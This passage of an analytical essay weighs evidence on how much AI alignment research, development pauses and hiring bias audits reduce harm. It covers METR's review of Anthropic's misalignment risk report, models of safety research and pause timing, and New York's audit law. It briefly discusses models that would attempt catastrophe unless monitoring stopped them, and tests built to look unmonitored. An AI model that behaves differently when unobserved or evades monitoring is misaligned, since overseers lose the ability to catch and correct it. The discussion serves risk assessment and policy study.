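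These parts have different implications for p and e. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, p is low whether or not anyone has done alignment research. If it could cause one but would not try, alignment training may be the reason p is low. If it would try but monitoring would stop it, p is low because of the safeguards.

METR assessed this argument in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind its conclusion would have detected a higher risk. Material that Anthropic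 had withheld from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is evidence that p was low for those models, but it is little evidence that e is high. Suppose a weak model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without any alignment training. The remaining risk is 0.1 per cent if the training does nothing and 0.01 per cent if it removes nine tenths of the hazard, and an evaluator would call both low. If a more dangerous model had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without training, the same two values of e would leave risks of 50 and 5 per cent. A finding of low risk would be good evidence about the training only for a model like the second.

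The review is not evidence that alignment training fails, either. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The capability part of the argument is also likely to weaken soonest. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.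 If p rises with the next models, there will be no record of a high e to support the argument instead.

Evidence about e must come from comparisons that hold capability fixed. Researchers could train two copies of a capable model, one with an alignment method and one without, and compare how often each misbehaves in tests designed to look unmonitored. The result would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to test. But unlike a finding that weak models are harmless, it could raise the lowest plausible e above zero, which a maxmin funder needs.

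### Choosing before anyone knows how safety research works

Gan asks what a regulator should do in the meantime. In his model, one company divides its computing power between capability research (50 per cent), safety research (5 per cent) and customers (45 per cent). If it keeps this split, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later step less dangerous. The regulator can increase the share for safety, but there are limits on how much service it can take from customers and how much delay it can impose.

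The regulator has to fix the shares before learning which of 13 "technologies" describes safety research. In some, safety research is more or less productive than in the baseline. In others, what researchers learn from today's models only partly applies to stronger ones, or the danger continues after the 18 months. In three, safety research also advances capability, a fifth as much per unit of computing as capability research does. Gan uses minimax regret, where regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best fixed shares for a regulator who knew the technology.

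In the main version, the computing power used for capability research can serve customers as soon as that research is finished. The regulator then raises the safety share to 14.5 per cent and takes all the increase from customers. The table gives results for six of the technologies. The values of e, calculated from Gan's probabilities, are for this increase in safety research, not for safety research as a whole.

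| Technology | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% for safety | e | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.23 | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.01 | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 0.22 | 5.4 |
| Spillover, weak and only partly transferable | 98.6% | 98.1% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
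| Spillover, and learning grows with total computing | 59.2% | 36.2% | 0.39 | 5.9 |

Although the productivity of safety research, e, varies enormously, not knowing it causes the regulator almost no regret. In this version of the model, that regret is zero across the ten technologies without spillover. When Gan varied the model's other assumptions in 12 ways, it never exceeded 1.13 percentage points. Regret from spillover was much larger, between 7.2 and 10.7 points.

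This is because productivity changes how much good each choice does, but not which choice is best. The regulator has already decided how much customers may lose, and within that limit, roughly the same division of computing is best whether safety research is strong or weak. For a funder choosing between alignment work and bias audits, however, audits could be the better choice if alignment work has only a weak effect. Gan's result is therefore reassuring only for someone who has already decided to have a safety budget and is choosing how to spend it.

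As in the scenarios based on Growiec and Prettner, e is smallest where the hazard is highest. This is partly because the 75 per cent figure here already accounts for the 5 per cent of computing spent on safety. If safety research is less productive than expected, the initial hazard is higher and extra research also achieves less.

In the model, extra safety research lowers the risk even when it spills over into capabilities, despite the large regret from spillover. The risk falls from 75 per cent to 58.7 per cent with spillover and to 58.1 per cent without it. By the model's equations, raising the safety share to 14.5 per cent speeds up capability research by about 1.8 per cent and ends the 18-month period about six days early. The risk is slightly higher with spillover because there is less time to learn.

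The regret arises because, with spillover, customers lose less from the policy than the regulator had allowed for. They get both better models and the computing power used for capability research sooner. A regulator who knew this would use the difference for more safety research and lower the risk to about 53.2 per cent, which is, oddly, lower than the best result without spillover. Knowing whether safety research spills over would remove all 5.9 points of worst-case regret, but knowing whether the research is weak would not reduce it.

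This favourable conclusion depends on there being only one company. The model represents competitors by a deadline, and they do not respond to what the company does. Critics of RLHF worry that competitors would respond, because a more useful product draws rivals into a race and published ideas help companies that do less safety research. Spillover could then raise the hazard by more than the research lowers it, and no regulator could offset the difference by adjusting one company's budget.

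The levels of risk are assumptions too. Gan takes the starting risk of 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40 per cent. He describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, and also tries starting risks from 5 to 90 per cent. He also chose the figure for spillover, a fifth of a unit of capability progress for each unit of safety research. A company that kept separate accounts of its safety and capability research could begin to replace this assumption with a measurement.

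## Pauses and slowdowns: what delay would change

A pause can add to the hazard, for instance by letting less careful developers catch up, so its e is positive only if people use the time to remove more hazard than the pause adds. Nobody has measured e for a pause. The evidence consists of arguments about what people would do with the time and a few models built on expert guesses.

### What the extra time is for

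In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that this made little sense then because models were too weak to deceive people or attack computer systems to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

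Governments and the public could use the time too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that society might need the option of more time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for this. The reduction in hazard from better institutions is hard to quantify, and the models below leave it out.

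Some people think a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If negotiations failed, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

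In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 km/h is not enough and that the driver has to stop. The comparison works if stopping makes the driver safe. But if AI systems already in use could cause a catastrophe, they could still do so during a pause.

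### State risk and step risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk accrues for each month the world spends at a given level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to do harm. Step risk accrues with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. Slowing down adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

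Suppose that today's models carry a risk of half a percentage point a month, and that moving to the next generation carries a risk of 10 points. If the move takes six months, the total risk is roughly 3 + 10 = 13 points. Taking a year raises the total to 6 + 10 = 16. But if researchers use the extra six months to halve the risk of the move, the total is 6 + 5 = 11. In this example, the delay lowers the total risk only if it removes more than 3 of the 10 points.

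In Gan's model, the net benefit of a short pause, per month, is

mA − w,

where m is the rate at which safety research lowers all later hazard, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the state risk of waiting for a month. The model covers the same 18 months as the one Gan used to divide a company's computing power, starting when AI can automate programming. At the start, m is 0.086, w is only 0.002, and A is 1.386. (A is a cumulative hazard, which can exceed 1. This one corresponds to a probability of 1 − exp(−1.386), or 75 per cent.) The net benefit is then about 0.117.

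This benefit falls over time, because w rises as the models get stronger, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. After about 16 months it becomes negative, so pausing makes catastrophe more likely. The exact date depends on how the company uses the computing power freed from capability research. A pause helps until month 16.7 if all of that power goes to safety research, but only until month 14.8 if the company uses all its computing power to serve customers. The simplest pause that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose in *How to pace the US frontier* is of the second kind, though they regard it as a stopgap.

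The table shows the risk of catastrophe, calculated from Gan's equations, with a three-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research. Without the pause, the risk is 75 per cent in every case.

| Pause starts at | Risk if the research achieves nothing | e | Risk if it is as productive as Gan assumes | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 75.2% | −0.002 | 55.0% | 0.27 |
| Month 12 | 76.3% | −0.02 | 59.4% | 0.21 |
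| Month 16 | 80.8% | −0.08 | 69.8% | 0.07 |
| Month 17 | 85.6% | −0.14 | 78.2% | −0.04 |

A maxmin government that thinks safety research might be useless would reject all four pauses, even the first, which could raise the risk by only 0.2 percentage points and might lower it by 20. Minimax regret recommends the first two pauses but narrowly rejects the one at month 16, which could add 5.8 points and remove at most 5.2. The pause at month 17 raises the risk in both columns.

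The late pauses do so much harm because the company keeps its most dangerous model in use. A pause that also took that model out of service would reduce w, so it could start much later and still help. But it would be harder on customers, and Gan does not model it.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a similar argument against rules that halt development only when a company can't show that a model is safe. A driver heading towards a cliff shouldn't wait until the edge to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. The table supports braking early even if everyone knows exactly where the edge is.

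Amodei's argument about 2023, by contrast, implies that a pause can come too early for researchers to learn much. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves the freed computing power to safety research. If early knowledge keeps its value, starting at once is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. Starting at once is still best if stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive. If half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete, waiting is better, but only slightly. Starting at the best time, month 9.2, leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for starting at once. But all these dates fall after AI can automate programming, so the results don't show whether a pause in 2023 would have been useful.

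The large benefits in these results also depend on m. Gan again set m so that a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research would leave a risk of 40 per cent, which means the e of 0.47 for that pause is an assumption of the model.

### Rivals and unused computing power

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports a slowdown but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

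A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives a numerical version of the argument about rivals. Suppose the chance that things go well is 80 per cent if a careful company develops advanced AI quickly, and 60 per cent if another company does. If the careful company stops alone, the risk doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, which is an e of −1. Its decision might persuade the others to stop too, which would lower the risk to, say, 10 per cent. Stopping is then better only if the chance of persuading them is above two thirds.

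This argument depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is, and the company may overrate itself. Another commenter guesses that Amodei puts the risk below 1 per cent if Anthropic gets there first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate", so he presumably sees less difference between the companies. If the risk were 30 per cent whichever company got there first, letting another go first would not increase it.

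A compulsory national pause avoids part of this problem by stopping all the country's companies at once, but it doesn't stop foreign rivals. Lifland and colleagues argue that a US pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead, and estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, a one-year national pause might avoid this danger, but the pause of many years that Lifland wants would require an agreement with China. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* says the plan works only internationally, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

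A pause that covered only the training or release of large models could also fail to stop development from moving to less careful places. Westover notes that a company with poor security can lose its algorithmic discoveries to people who will misuse them, even if it never builds a dangerous model itself. The company would keep making such discoveries if its research continued during the pause.

Another worry is that computing power will accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump afterwards. In Gan's model, a company's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is developing stronger models. After a 12-month pause it has four times as much, which makes capability research twice as fast. If the company then resumes spending half its computing power on that research, development that would have taken 18 months takes about 11, and the final milestone arrives about five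 months late instead of twelve.

This reduces the benefit of the pause but does not cancel it. The risk is 20 per cent if the company resumes in this way, and 15 per cent if it returns to its old pace and uses less of its computing power for capability research. The pause with the worse result also starts six weeks later, which may explain a little of the difference. However, Gan assumes that step risk depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. If a sudden jump is more dangerous because people have less time to notice problems, the model understates the harm.

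Not all critics of pauses expect this jump. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would end the momentum of investment and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little progress. The jump and the winter can hardly both follow the same pause, since companies that lose their investors will not quadruple their computing power. wolajacy also holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. That is a reason to count the lost benefits against a pause, but as a side effect that doesn't lower its e.

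### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A government that wants to slow AI down may have to promise its citizens that the danger will stay low and that no rival will overtake the country's companies. Gan calls the first promise a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard in any month, and the second a development deadline, which limits how late any level of capability may arrive. He asks when a regulator can guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research is.

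His ceiling is a hazard of 4.9 per cent a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The deadline allows a delay of 12 months, so development can take up to 30 months instead of 18. Without any safety research, the most capable model would by then have a state risk about 57 times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling, researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If they use all the company's computing power and are as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.

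If they are less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as assumed, they could not finish in 30 months even if the company did nothing else. In that case, no policy could satisfy both promises.

A real policy also has to leave some computing power for developing the stronger models. Gan's solution is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow the original path of development a year late. Because computing power has grown in the meantime, development then takes one eighth of the total instead of half.

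| Policy | Lowest productivity at which both promises hold (assumed level = 1) |
|---|---|
| Any policy | At least 0.57 |
| A year of safety research, then development with all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 |
| A year of safety research, then development with the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 |

The best possible policy therefore needs a productivity somewhere between 0.57 and 0.69, while the last policy fails even if Gan's assumption is correct. At a productivity of 0.69, the policy in the second row leaves a catastrophe risk of 8 per cent. But customers get no service until development ends, and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator knew productivity was at the assumed level, 7.5 months of initial research would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent.

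The bound is a worst-case requirement on the effect, like the condition on e_min for a maxmin funder. Evidence that safety research might be ten times as productive as Gan assumes would not help a regulator who could not rule out productivity at half the assumed level. If the regulator cannot rule out productivity close to zero, no ceiling below the final model's unprotected state risk is possible. Without measurements of this productivity, a regulator has little basis for ruling out any value.

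The bound also depends on the hazard, which Gan's regulator knows. Suppose that the ceiling stays at 4.9 per cent a month but the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. By Gan's equations, the productivity that any policy needs then falls from 0.57 to about 0.35. A regulator who knows neither number has to plan for the highest hazard and the lowest productivity together. (The bounds do not change if the ceiling falls in proportion to the hazard, as Gan also shows.)

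A regulator who can't guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline may still have a good reason to pause. At half the assumed productivity, no policy can meet both. But by the same equations, an immediate 12-month pause devoted to safety research would still lower the risk from 75 to about 38 per cent, an e of 0.5. The regulator can't, however, tell the public in advance how much safer the pause will make them.

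The guarantee also holds only if the companies comply, which Gan assumes. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would last only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The main purpose of the delay was to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary.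 Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

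The two assessments measure different things. Amodei compares six weeks with the lead that one company might have over another, so he is describing how the delay could set Anthropic back against its competitors. Lifland estimates how much later the danger arrives, and assumes that research and development continue during the six weeks. Staff can still improve existing models, run experiments and look for better algorithms, with help from current AI systems. If the decision had stopped only 5 to 7 per cent of the work leading to dangerous capabilities, one would expect a delay of 2 to 3 days.

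A general weakness of limits on pretraining is that they do not account for advances made outside it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree on limits based partly on how well pretrained models predict text. He acknowledged that such limits have this weakness.

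Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. This wait is much shorter than a six-week delay, but it applies to every such model. Lifland predicts that, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the predicted delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly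 behind the new one. None of these measures would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the delay would matter. Stopping all capability research for six weeks at the start of his 18 months would lower the risk from 75 to about 71 per cent, an e of about 0.05. Stopping it for 2 to 3 days would give an e of about 0.003 or 0.004.

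Even so, the 2 to 3 days measure only how much later the danger comes, not what Anthropic does to reduce it, so they are not an estimate of e. If the company used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, or to train it with a better alignment method, the step to that model would be less risky even if it happened on the same day. The figure is for the pretraining delay alone, so it probably also leaves out the effect of moving 100 people away from capability research. It doesn't cover the reactions of other companies either, which might follow Anthropic's example or use the time to catch up.

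A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had commented on earlier temporary changes of pace in September, telling Fortune (2026) that slowdowns need to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, and that companies must use the time to put serious preventative controls in place.

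Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators could check whether it had planned to start in November, and test its security and alignment methods before and after the delay. That would be some evidence of what six weeks can achieve, although they would still have to guess how much Anthropic would have improved without the delay.

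## Bias audits: documented harm, uncertain remedy

It is much easier to count unfair hiring decisions than to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million job applications that software from one company, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended or rejected them based on how they played. In 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, the model recommended Black applicants less than four fifths as often as the most-recommended group, a statistically significant gap. The same was true for Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent of positions. If the models for those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most-recommended group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

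The study is good evidence of a harm, but not of what any remedy achieves. Pymetrics was already trying to remove bias from every model it built, and the study covers only the models it put into use, so the study can't show whether those efforts failed or prevented a much larger gap.

### From an audit to fairer decisions

An audit reduces discrimination only if someone carries it out, it measures the right thing, and the result reaches a person who can act on it. That person then has to change or withdraw the tool, and the decisions applicants receive have to improve.

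Let q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄ be the probabilities that the audit happens, measures the right thing, reaches the right person and leads to a change, each on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. If the change removes a proportion r of the harm, then

a = q₁q₂q₃q₄r.

If r is 0.5, a is about 0.20 when each of the four probabilities is 0.8 and about 0.03 when each is 0.5. A law that requires audits might do better than this formula implies, because some employers will fix or drop a tool before anyone audits it.

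### Whether employers publish audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

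For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for employers' audit reports and notices as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers found audit reports for 18 of the 391 employers and notices for 13.

Those 95 per cent of employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

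Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might have a good reason, since a bad result could help someone sue under federal discrimination law, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day.

The city has not been good at catching violations. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department.

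The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* told companies to expect tougher enforcement in general, because the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It advised them to list their automated hiring tools. Tougher enforcement would probably raise q₁, but it might do little for the later steps. Local Law 144 lets the city fine an employer for a missing audit, but not for using a tool that the audit shows to be biased.

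### What the audits measure

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. *Null Compliance* had found only 9 ratios below 0.8 among 386. Both results can be right, because the samples differ and a single audit reports many ratios.

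Missing data make the ratios hard to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects half of the most successful group and 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.9. If the tool also rejected 20 applicants of unknown race, and all 20 were Black, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for every audit that disclosed the number of missing records, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

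Employers with too little data of their own may use "test data", and 16 per cent of the reports used it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so their audits could not show how the tool treats real people.

Employers may also pool their data with data from other employers that use the same tool, which can hide discrimination completely. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. A tool recommends 60 men and 30 women for one job, and 30 men and 60 women for the other. The ratio of the lower recommendation rate to the higher is 0.5 for each job, but 1 when the data are pooled. The pymetrics data show a milder version of this problem. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, even though many individual positions had ratios below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues therefore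 recommend that auditors test each position separately, and note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between separate and pooled tests.

Testing each position separately would still miss people whom many employers reject. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4 per cent got no recommendations, more than expected by chance.

An audit that compares only registrations with hires can also miss disparities in shortlisting. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5 per cent of the people who registered and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women's chance of being shortlisted was 0.786 times men's for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 times men's for full-time jobs.

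A reassuring but uninformative audit could even increase discrimination if it persuades employers to rely more on a biased tool. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The published audit apparently left out the number of applicants in each group.

### Who acts on the result

The best evidence that companies respond to audits comes from facial analysis. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classifies people in photographs as male or female, and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. After that audit became public, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found smaller accuracy gaps at the companies it had named than at companies it had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

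*Saving Face* (2020) repeated this comparison on another set of photographs and got the same result. It also found that Amazon and Microsoft, which had both released new versions of their software after public audits of gender classification, had their smallest gaps on that task. This suggests that companies fix what auditors have tested and may neglect the rest. The evidence isn't conclusive, since auditors didn't choose the companies at random and those companies might have improved anyway. Higher accuracy on a set of photographs also doesn't show how many people the software stopped harming.

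Hiring software is harder to correct in this way. Outsiders could test the facial analysis products, and the companies they named could change those products. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who usually lease their tools from a vendor. As *Null Compliance* explains, employers and their auditors typically lack access to a tool's training data and inner workings. The vendor could repair the tool, but the law doesn't require it to.

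The law's designers also hoped that applicants would use the audits to avoid biased employers, but the students often found nothing after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. An applicant who does find a worrying audit has no general right to a human review and may have to give up on the job.

Employers can always stop using the tool. Twitter stopped using its picture-cropping software for most previews after its own staff and outside researchers confirmed that it favoured white faces. It showed the whole image instead. This removed the software's bias from those previews entirely, because uncropped previews don't involve choosing between faces.

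Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers have avoided hiring tools because of the law, even without enforcement. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. People who screen applications instead may also be biased, and no law requires employers to audit them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 10.6 per cent for pymetrics, because the methods differ and some of the companies may have used software, but it is good reason not to assume that withdrawing a tool removes the harm.

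### When a fairness measure does harm

An employer can improve an impact ratio by levelling down, which means making the advantaged group worse off without helping anyone in the disadvantaged group. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.70. If the employer rejects eight more men, the ratio rises to 0.81, although no additional woman gets a recommendation.

In hiring, levelling down might still help the recommended women slightly, since they would have fewer rivals for the job. But in medicine, making diagnostic software less accurate for men to match its accuracy for women would harm men without helping women.

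A fairness rule can also give people something that later hurts them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) analyses a bank that must lend to two groups at equal rates. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so a loan to someone unlikely to repay can leave that person worse off.

Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if that chance is above 80 per cent. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 per cent chance and 60 have a 50 per cent chance. In the other group of 900 people, 720 have a 90 per cent chance and 180 have a 50 per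 cent chance.

| Lending rule | Loans to the disadvantaged group | Average change in that group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever is most profitable | 20 | +10.5 |
| Equal rates for both groups | 80 | −3.0 |
| Everyone who would gain on average | 40 | +12.0 |

Under the equal-rates rule, the bank does best by lending to 80 per cent of each group. Lending to fewer people in the larger group would lose it too much business, so it accepts losses on the smaller one. Forty people in the disadvantaged group get loans that lower their scores on average.

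Liu and colleagues prove that equal lending rates can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The same is true of a rule that equalises rates only among people who would repay. Under a mild assumption, a bank that maximises profit never lowers the average, though it may do less good than a well-designed rule. Equal rates are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay.

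The lending result doesn't transfer easily to screening job applicants. In the model, being refused a loan doesn't affect a person's score, but losing a chance at a job can harm an applicant, and an unsuccessful interview does little damage. The closest parallel would be a rule that led employers to hire people likely to fail and be dismissed.

The notices that accompany audits might backfire too. *Null Compliance* cites research in which equal-opportunity and diversity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. Such statements can also increase discrimination by encouraging applicants to reveal information that triggers an employer's bias. Nobody seems to have tested whether notices about hiring software have either effect.

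### Measuring what audits achieve

The studies of Local Law 144 have measured how many employers publish audits, what the audits contain and how well the city checks them, but not the law's effect on employment discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that it is impossible to know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

Gerchick and colleagues came closest to a comparison over time. They found companion reports from 2024 for 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. But some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and others mixed old and new data. The researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed, because they had no version numbers.

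Better records would solve much of this problem, and part of a repair's effect could be measured quickly. A pymetrics model always produces the same output from the same game results, so Bommasani and colleagues could work out how 939 applicants would have fared under 495 models, most of which had never been used to assess them. A vendor could likewise run past applicants through a tool before and after a repair. This would show how much the repair changed the recommendations, though not who would have been hired.

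A city could measure the effect of audits by choosing positions at random for a thorough audit, sending the results to both employer and vendor, and comparing these positions with the rest a year or two later. Bommasani and colleagues had enough data on Black applicants to test 772 positions. Suppose the city audited half that many and left the other half unaudited, and that the share with a significant gap was 10.6 per cent without audits and 5.3 per cent with them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a, the proportional reduction in that share, would then run from about 0.17 to 0.70.

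The range is wide but excludes zero. If the funder ignored values outside it, audits would be sure to save at least 1.7 of the 10 units of documented harm in the earlier example. This would break the tie that arises under maxmin when both audits and alignment work might achieve nothing. If the highest possible hazard were 10 per cent, alignment work would have to be sure to remove more than 1.7 per cent of the hazard to beat audits.

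The trial could also leave the city unsure whether audits helped or did harm. If the two groups of positions had the same rate of significant gaps, a could be anything from about −0.5 to 0.3. The city could then change the audits and try again, or run a larger trial. Four times as many positions would narrow the range to about −0.2 to 0.2.

Effects on people's later careers would take longer to measure, but researchers can observe them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that Liu and colleagues assume an exact, known relationship between a decision and its later effect. It offers a way to train fairer software without knowing that relationship, using any later outcome that people can measure. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has no such outcomes to learn from until it is too late.
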